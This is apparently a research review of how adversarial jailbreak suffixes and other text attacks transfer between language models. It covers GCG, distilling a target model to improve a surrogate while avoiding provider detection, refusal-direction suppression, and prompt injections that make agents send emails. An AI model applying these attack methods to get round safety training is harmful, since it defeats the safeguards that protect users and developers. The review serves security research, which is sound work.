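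Claude 2 could still produce forbidden material. In one example, it complied after a researcher started a word game that replaced the key terms of the request with other words, then sent the disguised request with a suffix. Zou and colleagues call such successes anecdotal, and a person had done much of the work, so the example is weak evidence for transfer. But it shows that a low score against ready-made suffixes does not guarantee safety from an attacker who adapts. Zou and colleagues expected that this kind of rewording could be automated, and noted that researchers had beaten every similar detector for image classifiers.

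### Disclosure and publication

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publishing. Metz (2023) reports in the *New York Times* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI learned of the methods earlier in the same week. That is enough time to block a few strings, but hardly enough to retrain a model.

The researchers published their whole method, including code. According to Metz, they released some working suffixes but withheld others to limit misuse. This offered limited protection, since anyone with the code and suitable hardware could make new ones. For the demonstrations on their web page, they chose GPT-3.5 answers that they judged vague enough to do little harm.

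Zou and colleagues said they published in full because the techniques were simple, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team would have found them eventually. They also thought publication would add little harm for the time being, because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely. They expected the danger to grow as companies built systems that act on their own, and wanted people to understand the risk before then. The argument about dedicated teams doesn't cover people who can run someone else's code but couldn't have written it, though in 2023 those people could use handwritten jailbreaks with far less trouble.

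The companies replied in the *Times* in general terms. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was researching ways to block such attacks and had more work to do. Hannah Wong of OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks and said OpenAI was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said Bard already had important guardrails of the kind the research proposed, and that Google would keep improving them. Somesh Jha, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who also worked at Google, called the paper "a game changer" that might force the industry to rethink its guardrails.

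Metz connected the paper to an argument about open models. Some people in the industry had criticised Meta for letting anyone use its technology, and Meta replied that openness speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks. Vicuna and Guanaco are built on Meta's LLaMA. Both sides could cite the result, because LLaMA's open release had made the attack possible and had also let outsiders discover a weakness in three companies' closed products.

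Zou and colleagues expected some of the published strings to stop working soon, because the companies now knew about them. None of the spokespeople in Metz's article confirmed that their company had blocked any. Blocking a known string is easy but doesn't fix the underlying weakness. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz, "You can create as many of these attacks as you want".

### A wider test on open models

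*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) tested how reliable this kind of transfer is, using the term "triggers" for the suffixes. The 2024 preprint was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, where "universal" means that a suffix works across models rather than across requests.

All 13 models in the study were open-weight. Developers had trained six of them for safety with preference optimisation: two sizes of Google's Gemma, two sizes of Meta's Llama-2-Chat, and two versions of Starling. The other seven were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat.

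Meade and colleagues ran GCG on three sets of source models from the original paper: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They built three suffixes on each set. They used 25 requests from a curated part of AdvBench, because the full benchmark is repetitive (25 of its requests contain the word "bomb").

The researchers used Llama-Guard, an open classifier, to label answers harmful or harmless. They checked its labels against their own reading of 256 answers and got an agreement score of 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama-Guard can label an answer harmful even if the answer is unrelated to the request, so it may overcount successful attacks.

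They reported the rise in ASR over no attack:

ΔASR = ASR with the suffix − ASR without it

They set negative results to zero. The subtraction matters for weakly protected models such as Koala, which gave harmful answers to 32% of the AdvBench requests with no suffix, according to the preprint. A suffix that scored 40% on Koala would therefore have a ΔASR of only 8 points.

On all six preference-optimised models, the mean ΔASR was close to zero for every set of source models, even though the researchers gave the attacker an advantage by scoring each suffix on the same 25 requests they had used to build it. On the other seven models, which were not preference-optimised, results were mixed. Suffixes from two of the three sets transferred somewhat to MPT, and suffixes built only on Vicuna transferred to Guanaco-7B and Koala, but others failed to transfer.

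System messages, the text a chat program puts before the user's message, might have contributed to some models' resistance. Those for Llama-2, Starling and OpenChat included long instructions to avoid harmful content, while those for Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT only described a helpful assistant. This might help explain why OpenChat was hard to attack even though it wasn't trained with preference optimisation. But Gemma resisted without a system message, so system messages can't explain the whole pattern.

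Meade and colleagues tried two other attacks built on Vicuna. BEAST extends a suffix one token at a time, without gradients, and keeps the most promising versions. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks by repeatedly altering and selecting them. Neither transferred consistently, and both did especially badly on the preference-optimised models. The BEAST result is weak evidence about transfer because the attack often failed on its own source model. In a check against the original BEAST paper, it succeeded on Vicuna-7B only 33% of the time on the requests used to build it, compared with 95% in the original.

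### Suffixes built on the resistant models

Meade and colleagues tested whether the suffixes failed because Vicuna and Guanaco were too different from the targets. They built suffixes on the six preference-optimised models, individually and in pairs from the same family, but these didn't transfer consistently either. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, although the two models are from the same family.

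This failure is partly because the suffixes built on the 13B model barely worked even on that model, with a mean ΔASR of 4 points. Two of the three got no harmful answers after 24 hours of searching, so the third must have worked on about three of the 25 requests. The 13B results are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to find a suffix for that model than of how much it differs from the smaller model in its family.

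Models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. The clearest case is a model that Meade and colleagues made by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B on conversations that included answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, this model gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time on average across five sets of harmful requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat never did, according to the preprint. After 100 steps of GCG, this model and others trained by imitation had a ΔASR of at least 40 points, while Llama-2-7B-Chat was still at zero.

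This suggests that preference optimisation makes models more robust, but a controlled comparison in the final version did not support this. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, with 1.3 billion weights, on the same data, one by imitation and one by DPO, a form of preference optimisation. Both were about equally easy to attack. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or had too little data for DPO to work well. The larger preference-optimised models also differ from the others in ways besides the training method, any of which could explain their resistance. For example, several had gone through extensive testing by people trying to break them.

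The suffixes generalized better across requests than across models. Those that worked on models trained by imitation also worked on requests not used in the search, including some from quite different areas, such as hate speech. A suffix can therefore overcome nearly all of one model's refusals but have no effect on another model.

### Repeating the original experiment

Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the original experiment using the original set-up: 25 random AdvBench requests, 500 steps, two Vicunas and two Guanacos as source models, and 388 new requests. They judged responses by refusal-phrase matching, which they identify as the original method, and took the best of three suffixes for each model. Their results for both Vicunas, Guanaco-7B and MPT were similar to those of Zou and colleagues. Only the MPT result shows transfer, because the other three were source models.

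Meade and colleagues found no transfer on Llama-2-7B-Chat, even with the lenient judge and the best of three suffixes. They note that the original paper reports no transfer rate for this model, although Zou and colleagues list it among the models they tested. Meade and colleagues conclude that their results differ from the original paper's mainly because they cover a wider range of models, not because of the judge or the other changes.

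The searches in the main test averaged about 1,730 steps, more than three times as many as the original searches. That may have made the suffixes transfer less well, an effect Zou and colleagues had found with long searches. But the suffixes still failed on Llama-2 in the repeat, which used 500 steps.

In an appendix, Meade and colleagues tested two closed models with the same approach. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result because OpenAI might have patched the models against such suffixes without telling anyone, and outsiders can't see what filters or system messages surround a closed model. These reasons apply more to the GPT-4 result, since a hidden patch or filter could explain why suffixes failed but wouldn't make them work.

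### How both papers can be right

Zou and colleagues showed that a small team can find suffixes that break some closed models. Meade and colleagues showed that a typical run of the method doesn't produce a suffix that works on most other models, but they explicitly do not rule out that transferable suffixes exist.

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of most interest | Five closed models | Six preference-optimised open models |
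| Test requests | 388 new ones | The 25 used to build the suffix |
| Length of search | 500 steps | About 1,730 steps on average |
| Score | Best suffix, or any of four | Average of three suffixes, minus the rate with no suffix |

The last row can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose that three suffixes succeed on 60%, 0% and 0% of requests, and that the model refuses everything without them. The best suffix scores 60%, and so does an ensemble of all three, but the average is 20%. The 60% matters to an attacker who can try all three, while the average is more useful for judging whether the method is dependable. Real GCG runs also vary. Of the three suffixes that Meade and colleagues built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, two got no harmful answers from that model and the third got a few.

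Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted even the best of three suffixes, so scoring can't explain everything and the targets themselves must differ. GPT-3.5 was vulnerable in both papers, although OpenAI had trained it with preference optimisation too, so this kind of training doesn't reliably stop transfer. The six open models and Claude 2 were already hard to attack in this way.

The papers differ most on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues' best single suffix raised GPT-4's compliance from 8.0% to 34.5%, while Meade and colleagues saw little effect with new suffixes. OpenAI may have changed the model or added a filter between the two studies, or the newer suffixes may have been worse. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right because they can't repeat the tests on the same GPT-4 weights, as they can with Llama-2.

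## Why do some attacks carry over to another model and others not?

An attack is more likely to transfer if it works reliably on the surrogate and if the surrogate represents text similarly to the target. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on open models, because researchers can examine the internals of both models. Suffixes found by gradient search also overfit to the surrogate, which probably explains many of the failures that Meade and colleagues recorded.

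### Learning from another model's answers

The earliest explanation for the 2023 results came from Zou and colleagues, who suggested that the attacks transferred because the surrogate had been trained on the target's answers, as Vicuna had been on ChatGPT's. When they compared suffixes from different source models, those built on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers had the highest average success rate against a set of black-box models.

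This comparison couldn't test the explanation because it averaged results over several targets. If learning from the target is what matters, each surrogate should do best against the model whose answers it was trained on. The Claude-trained models may just have been good surrogates for every target, perhaps because they were harder to break and the search had to find a stronger suffix. A proper test would train copies of one base model on different models' answers and check whether each copy's suffixes work best on the model it learned from.

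### Measuring how alike two models are

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured how similarly two models represent the same text, whatever the reason for the similarity.

A model's representation of a token is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for that token. Researchers can compare two models' representations by checking which prompts have similar lists within each model. They can't compare the lists directly between models, because the lists may differ in length (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in the 70B version) and the tenth number in one model has no counterpart in another.

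Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca. They recorded the representation of each prompt's last token at a layer 80% of the way through the network. For every prompt, they found the k other prompts with the closest representations and drew a link to each of them. The similarity of two models is then

similarity = links found in both models ÷ links found in at least one of them

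This is called the mutual nearest-neighbour measure. Here is a made-up example with four prompts and k = 1, so each prompt has one link.

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model 1 | Nearest prompt in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: "How do I bake bread?" | B | B |
| B: "How do I make pizza dough?" | A | A |
| C: "Write a poem about the sea" | D | D |
| D: "Write a poem about bread" | C | A |

Model 1 puts the bread poem closest to the other poem, while model 2 puts it closest to the question about bread. The other three links are the same in both models. Counting both links from the bread poem, there are five distinct links, and the models share three, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

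In the real experiment k was 100, which gave each model a million links. The score depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so stretching or rotating one model's representations doesn't change it, and it works for models with different tokenizers. Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts so that two models wouldn't look similar merely because they refuse the same requests. They chose the 80% layer because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look a little stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

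### Twenty models and 10,329 attacks

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 adversarial inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from each model, more than two million in total. A judge built on GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it gave the harmful help requested.

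They defined an attack's strength as the average of its ten scores and its success as the highest. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. The difference matters because models are inconsistent. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers included both the lowest possible score and the highest. A researcher who tries an attack only once on the target could easily record a failure for an attack that works on the next try.

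For each pair of models, the researchers used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They counted a top score above 0.5 as a success. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. It is 0.5 if strength on the source doesn't help predict success on the target, and 1 if every successful attack was stronger on the source than every failed one.

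The 20 models form 190 pairs. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer in each pair, because their similarity measure is the same in both directions. In pairs with high similarity, an attack's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other fairly well. Results varied in pairs with low similarity, and some of these also had high AUROCs. So similar representations seem to be enough for attacks to carry over in this sense, but they aren't necessary.

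The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-weight Llamas, so the result is only weak evidence that the correlation strengthens with model size. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) described the correlation across all the models as loose.

A high AUROC also doesn't mean that most attacks transfer. If the same 2% of attacks worked on each of two models, the AUROC would be close to 1 even though an attacker would fail 98% of the time. Angell said that many of the jailbreaks in the study had low success rates. The finding is most useful for choosing which attacks to send, because an attack that works on every try against a similar open model is more likely to transfer than one that barely works.

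Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the conference version of the study, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that jailbreaks which give the model a persona transfer far more often than those which put the request in a cipher. They think persona prompts exploit the way models in general represent language, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. A simpler possibility is that a cipher can fail on a second model because that model can't read it, whatever its safety training. In one example from the talk, a prompt with its vowels removed confused the model, which answered a harmless question about controlling a computer remotely.

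These results are weaker evidence about adversarial suffixes than about jailbreaks in general, because two of the strategies append ready-made GCG suffixes but most of the others reword, encode or reframe the request. This may be why the study found no pairs of similar models with poor transfer, while Meade and colleagues found that suffixes failed to transfer even between two sizes of Llama-2.

### Is it the representations or the safety training?

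Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks transfer because of flaws in how models represent text, not only because of gaps in safety training. Their main reason is that the similarity between two models' representations of harmless prompts, which don't trigger refusals, predicts which harmful prompts will get through.

A listener at Angell's talk objected that a Llama model would have almost identical representations before and after refusal training, but completely different refusal behaviour. The listener suggested measuring similarity on harmful and borderline requests instead of harmless ones. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker measure, so a correlation found with them is more impressive. He accepted that someone could construct a counterexample, and said this was why the study used so much data.

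Safety training seems to have a large effect on whether an attack works at all. Meade and colleagues found that GCG broke their imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat far more easily than the original, although both came from the same base model. Nobody measured how similar the two models' representations were, but models with a common base usually start out with much more similar representations than models from different companies. Similar representations may help determine which of the attacks that work on one model also work on another.

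### Making a surrogate more like its target

Another weakness of the correlation is that models from the same family, which have similar representations, often share training data too, and developers sometimes train one on another's outputs. Any of these could be the real cause of transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change the similarity directly through distillation, training the attacker's surrogate (the student) on the outputs of the target (the teacher).

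They did this in four steps:

1. Send the teacher 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions and save its answers.
2. Collect 5,120 refusals from the student itself, ten for each of 512 harmful requests.
3. Train the student on both sets, going through the data once.
4. Find attacks that work on the student and try them on the teacher.

The student's training data includes refusals because fine-tuning on harmless data alone tends to destroy a model's safety training. According to Angell, a student trained without them stopped refusing anything, and attacks on such a model would be pointless. The teacher receives no harmful requests until the final step, which makes the attacker less likely to be noticed by companies that watch for people trying to jailbreak their models. Angell said researchers he knew had received emails from AI companies asking what they were doing.

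In 2016, Papernot and colleagues also trained a surrogate on their target's answers, but theirs was a small image classifier trained from scratch. The student in this study is a downloaded chatbot that can already produce fluent text and refuse requests. The study's experiments took less than two weeks in total on one server with eight high-end graphics processors.

The researchers tried three pairs, each with a teacher and student from different model families. The similarity figures below come from the paper. The paper shows the transfer gains only as charts, so the last column gives Angell's rough description, from his talk, of the gains for GCG suffixes built on the student.

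| Teacher (target) | Student (surrogate) | Rise in similarity | Relative rise in transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 | marginal |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 | almost 50% |
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) | more than 50% |

For the largest pair, the rise from 0.28 to 0.42 means the share of each model's links also found in the other grew from about 44% to 59%. This is a large change, since pairs in the earlier comparison rarely scored above 0.5. Most of the rise came early in training, so an attacker might need far fewer than 52,000 answers, although the study didn't test how few would be enough. Distilling one Llama into a smaller Llama barely changed their similarity, possibly because models in one family are already about as similar as this method can make them.

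The researchers tested the students with two kinds of attack. The first was the original set of 10,329 inputs. From these, they selected the attacks above a certain strength on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose as distillation went on. Since the attacks and the teacher stayed the same, the average rose only because different attacks passed the strength threshold, not because any attack worked better on the teacher.

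A jailbreak called AIM, which asks the model to play an amoral character, shows how the average success of transferred attacks can rise without any new attack working. AIM had a strength of almost 0.9 on the original Qwen-2.5-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B resisted it. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it largely resisted AIM too. AIM prompts then drop out of the set of strong attacks on Qwen, which raises the set's average success on Llama. An attacker would still benefit, because Qwen has become a better guide to what will work on Llama.

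The other test gives better evidence that the attacks became stronger. The researchers ran GCG on each student before and after distillation, using a target reply from a copy of the model whose refusals they had switched off, and sent the resulting suffixes to the teacher. These results also count only attacks that were strong on the student, but the suffixes found before and after distillation are different, so they could have improved. At every strength threshold, the suffixes from the distilled student transferred better.

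This experiment is closer to the missing test of the 2023 hypothesis, but it is still incomplete because it compares each student with its earlier self, not with a copy trained on some third model's answers. It therefore can't separate the effect of this particular teacher from that of more training. Transfer and similarity also didn't rise in step during the distillation, which the researchers attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. The introduction to the 2025 version says that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer. The conference version's abstract uses "systematically" instead, but still attributes the improvement to the increase in similarity. With three pairs and one training run for each, the experiment is better evidence that distillation improves transfer than that similarity is the reason.

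All the teachers were open models, and the researchers needed access to their internals to measure the similarity. An attacker can distil a closed model using only its answers, without that measurement. It is unknown whether the gains would be as large for a 14-billion-parameter student of a far bigger closed model.

### What a suffix does inside a model

Explaining transfer by the similarity between models leaves out what the attack changes inside them. The most developed account of that change involves the refusal direction, which the IRIS attack suppresses. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

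Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether this direction predicts which suffixes carry over. They defined three quantities:

- The refusal connectivity of a request is how far its activations lie along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- The suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that figure.
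- The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the first measured refusal. A harmful request has activations (5, 1), and adding a suffix changes them to (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 5 − 2 = 3, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

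Ball and colleagues ran GCG on 100 harmful requests for each of four open models, using 100 different random seeds per request, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not built for, which gave 990,000 results per model. They used Llama-3-70B to label which attempts succeeded, and in a check its labels matched those of human readers 98.65% of the time.

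The table shows how the odds of success change when one of these quantities is one standard deviation higher. The figures are converted from the paper's regression coefficients, and each comes from a regression on that quantity alone.

| Quantity | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | × 13 | × 18 | × 35 | × 3.6 |
| Orthogonal shift | × 4.2 | × 1.1 | × 13 | × 2.9 |
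| Refusal connectivity | no clear effect | × 0.2 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

For an attack on Qwen with a 10% chance of success, multiplying the odds by 13 raises that chance to about 60%. When Ball and colleagues combined all three quantities in one calculation, the push still mattered on every model, while the orthogonal shift helped attacks on two models and hindered them on the other two. Higher refusal connectivity made requests harder to jailbreak on every model except Llama-3.2, where it had no clear effect.

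A suffix's success on a new request depended little on how similar in meaning that request was to the one the suffix was built for. A suffix built for a request about hacking, for example, should work about as well on unrelated requests as on other requests about hacking. This fits the idea that successful suffixes weaken refusal in general.

Part of this result is close to true by definition. Refusing depends heavily on activity along the refusal direction, so suffixes that stop a model from refusing should reduce that activity. Experiments that deliberately change the push are more informative. Ball and colleagues rewarded GCG for a larger push on Llama-3.2 and tried six weights for the reward. The best weight raised success from 1.4% to 2.1% of 40,000 combinations of suffix and request, and the largest weights lowered success. Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised success from 1.5% to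 2.7% of 2,000 combinations. Rewording requests to lower their refusal connectivity also helped, but the correlation was weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2). Huang and colleagues got a much larger gain by suppressing the refusal direction on Llama-3, so how much this helps depends on the details of the search.

### From one request to another, and from one model to another

Nearly all of that evidence comes from using one suffix on many requests to the same model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues tested only Llama-3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes built on Llama-3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than the reverse. On Qwen, suffixes with a larger push were again more likely to succeed. So few suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama-3.2 that the researchers found no clear effect there.

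Similarity can't fully explain the difference between the two directions, because Llama-3.2 is exactly as similar to Qwen as Qwen is to Llama-3.2. Qwen was easier to jailbreak in general, so a suffix strong enough for Llama-3.2 may have been more than strong enough for Qwen. But when Meade and colleagues tried building suffixes on resistant models, using six that were preference-optimised, the suffixes still didn't transfer consistently.

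The refusal direction could help explain the similarity results. Each model has its own refusal direction, and on this account a suffix transfers if it pushes both models' activations away from refusal. That is more likely if the same text changes both models' activations in similar ways. Nobody has yet tested this full explanation for adversarial suffixes by measuring, across many pairs of models, both how similar the models are and how far a suffix pushes each one's activations away from refusal.

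Another explanation of how suffixes work involves the model's attention, but it again covers only transfer between requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* compared 350 GCG suffixes on 30 harmful instructions, and the suffixes that worked on the most requests also had the strongest influence over the model's attention just before its reply. The same pattern held among attempts the model refused, so the strong influence is less likely to be just a side effect of success. But a suffix can dominate attention in one model and have little effect in another, and these measurements don't show how often that happens.

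### Why suffixes fail on other models

GCG's loss is computed only on the source models, so the search also exploits accidents of their training. Zou and colleagues suspected this kind of overfitting in their long runs.

Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), describes a similar kind of overfitting. Lin built attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, sent them to Llama-2-13B-Chat, and examined how much importance each model gave to the different words of the prompt. On the source model, the added text draws focus away from the words that show harmful intent. This effect depends on how that model generates text, so it is unreliable on another model. The target can give weight to the harmful words again and refuse.

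Lin and three colleagues had proposed a way around this in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025). Their method rewords the request, without adding an optimised string, so that the model's focus spreads evenly over the neutral words and the harmful ones stand out less. One example in the thesis uses BERT-Large, an older and much smaller language model, as the surrogate for Llama-2-13B-Chat. If BERT can serve as a surrogate for a chatbot, the method must rely on properties of language that very different models pick up, which is consistent with Angell and colleagues' result for persona prompts.

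This account explains failures better than successes. Three of Zou and colleagues' suffixes, with no protection against overfitting except a limit of 500 steps, worked on a large share of requests to GPT-3.5. A single run can evidently find both weaknesses that other models share and weaknesses that they don't, and the final suffix will exploit some of each. This would also help explain why results vary so much between runs, since the random seed would affect which kind the search finds.

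*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. Its argument starts from two networks that give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Suppose one network doubles a number and then halves it, while the other flips the sign and then flips it back, so both return the number they received. An attacker who adds 2 to the input raises both outputs by 2, but adding 2 to the intermediate value raises the first network's output by 1 and lowers the second's by 2.

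In the same study, attacks on the internal representations of language models jailbroke the models they were built for but failed on others. An adversarial suffix can transfer because it is ordinary text, which every model can receive unchanged. Transfer still isn't guaranteed, since many of Meade and colleagues' suffixes failed. A later version of the study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, says that attacks on representations transfer only when the models' internal geometries match well enough. It treats adversarial images as attacks of this kind because each model converts images into internal representations in its own way.

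### Closed products with open relatives

If similar models share weaknesses, the best surrogate for a closed product should be an open model from the same developer. The two may share training data and methods, and the product may sometimes run on weights the developer has also released. *Imprompter* (2024) searched for adversarial prompts on open Mistral and GLM models, then tested them on the same developers' chat products.

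If a closed product runs on publicly released weights, an attacker already has white-box access to the underlying model. The attack only has to work despite what the company has added or changed, such as a system message, a filter or a different version of the weights. This requires much less transfer than an attack that goes from Vicuna to Claude. A successful attack would therefore show that the company's safeguards didn't stop it, but would be weak evidence that attacks carry over between unrelated models.

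It is less certain that attacks would transfer from OpenAI's and Google's open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma, to the closed GPT and Gemini models behind their main products. Angell and colleagues included seven Gemma models in their comparison, but no Gemini model. Their results suggest that an open model from the same developer would be a promising surrogate if its representations were close to those of the closed model. Having the same developer doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer, as the failures between the two Llama-2 models show.

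Outsiders can't measure how similar gpt-oss is to GPT, or Gemma to Gemini, because the calculation requires the internals of both models. OpenAI and Google have those internals for their own models, so before releasing an open model, they could compute its similarity to their closed models, run GCG on it and count how many of the resulting suffixes work on their products.

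## Do text attacks built on open models still work on recent closed models?

Gibberish strings built on open models now rarely work on the leading closed models. Readable prompts developed on open models seem to work more often, but reported success rates range from a few per cent to more than a third, and the studies differ in almost everything that affects these rates.

Four papers from 2026 used open models to build or choose text attacks. Xu and colleagues used TAO-Attack, their improved version of GCG, to find a universal suffix on Vicuna-7B, then tried it on four OpenAI and Google models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used GCG to build prompt injections on a small Qwen model, then tried them on larger Qwen models and four closed models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from readable jailbreaks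 and used gradients to change some of the tokens. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) used an open model to learn which of 70 known jailbreaks to send.

| Study | Source model | Attack | Closed target (first released) | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Universal suffix | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Phrase filter, GPT-4 Turbo, then people | 82% |
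| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Universal suffix | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | Same | 8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Universal suffix | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | Same | 6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Universal suffix | Gemini 2 Flash (2024) | Same | 4% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GCG prompt injection | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Software check of what the model did | below 2% each |
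| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GCG prompt injection | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Same | 1.9% or 7.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Altered readable prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Safety classifier | 20.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Altered readable prompts | GPT-4.1 (2025) | Same | 29.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Altered readable prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Same | 36.2% |
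| Shukla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Choice among 70 known jailbreaks | Grok, from xAI | Gemma-3-27B | 21% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was about three years old when Xu and colleagues published. GPT-5 was probably months old when Hofer and colleagues tested it, since they describe it as the frontier at the time. The Grok case study names no version, so the age of its target is unclear. The newest closed model named in any of the studies discussed here is Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, so these figures don't show how often the attacks work on closed models released since mid-2026.

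### High scores on old models

Xu and colleagues optimised their suffix on 25 requests, then tested it on a set that included those 25. With the same procedure, plain GCG scored 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0% on GPT-4 Turbo, 4% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0% on Gemini 2 Flash. Their better search scored 52 points higher on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest target, and 2 to 8 points higher on the other three. Three years of work on optimisers has mostly improved attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already easy to break.

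*SALSA* (2026) has the same problem. It trains a model to write new suffixes, using examples built on Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and reports near-total success on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its other closed target is GPT-4o, from 2024. The paper takes its results as a sign that suffixes exploit a "shared adversarial structure" rather than the details of single requests. But transferred suffixes have worked on GPT-3.5 in every study described so far that tested it, so another success on it is little evidence about other models. Researchers have a decent reason to keep including it, since the results can be compared with those from 2023. The problem is claiming success on "closed-source models" when most of that success is on a model OpenAI superseded long ago.

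Attacks that work on one closed model can be much less effective on another released a few months later. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) tested several attacks on GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and GPT-5, from August 2025. The rival attacks scored between 4.33% and 43.33% on GPT-4.1, and all of them scored 0% on GPT-5. The paper's own attack, which works on the meaning of the text, fell from 44.33% to 1.67%, and a stronger version fell from 46.67% to 18.67%. Testing only GPT-4.1 would have suggested that several of these attacks worked on current models.

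### Strings built on one small Qwen model

Hofer and colleagues studied agents, programs in which a language model uses tools such as email on a user's behalf. They tested them in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the workplace chat service Slack. In one case, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event, and the calendar entry the agent reads contains an instruction to email a stranger. The attack counts as a success only if the agent sends the simulated email, so no judge has to interpret the model's answer. Getting a model to call the right tool with the right details is harder than getting it to write a paragraph of forbidden text.

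The researchers adapted GCG to this setting. They optimised for a reply that began by agreeing to the attacker's request ("Ok, I will email…") instead of the usual "Sure, here is". The search ran for 800 steps and optimised 15 tokens before the request and 15 after it, leaving the request itself in plain English. They built some strings for a single case and other, universal strings on 18 cases at once. On the source model, Qwen3-4B, the single-case strings succeeded in 23.0% of runs and the universal ones in 24.1%.

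The transfer test was limited to 20 cases whose strings had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Model | Single-case strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

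The selection explains why the source model's rate is 61.3% here but 23.0% over the full set of cases. It is a sensible way to test whether working strings transfer, but it makes the transfer rates higher than they would be for randomly chosen strings. If strings that failed on Qwen3-4B never worked elsewhere, the 24.7% on Qwen3-32B would fall to about 9% without the selection. But an attacker can test strings on their own copy of the source model and discard the ones that fail, so the selected rates are the right ones for a careful attacker. Even the selected strings almost always failed on GPT-5 and Claude.

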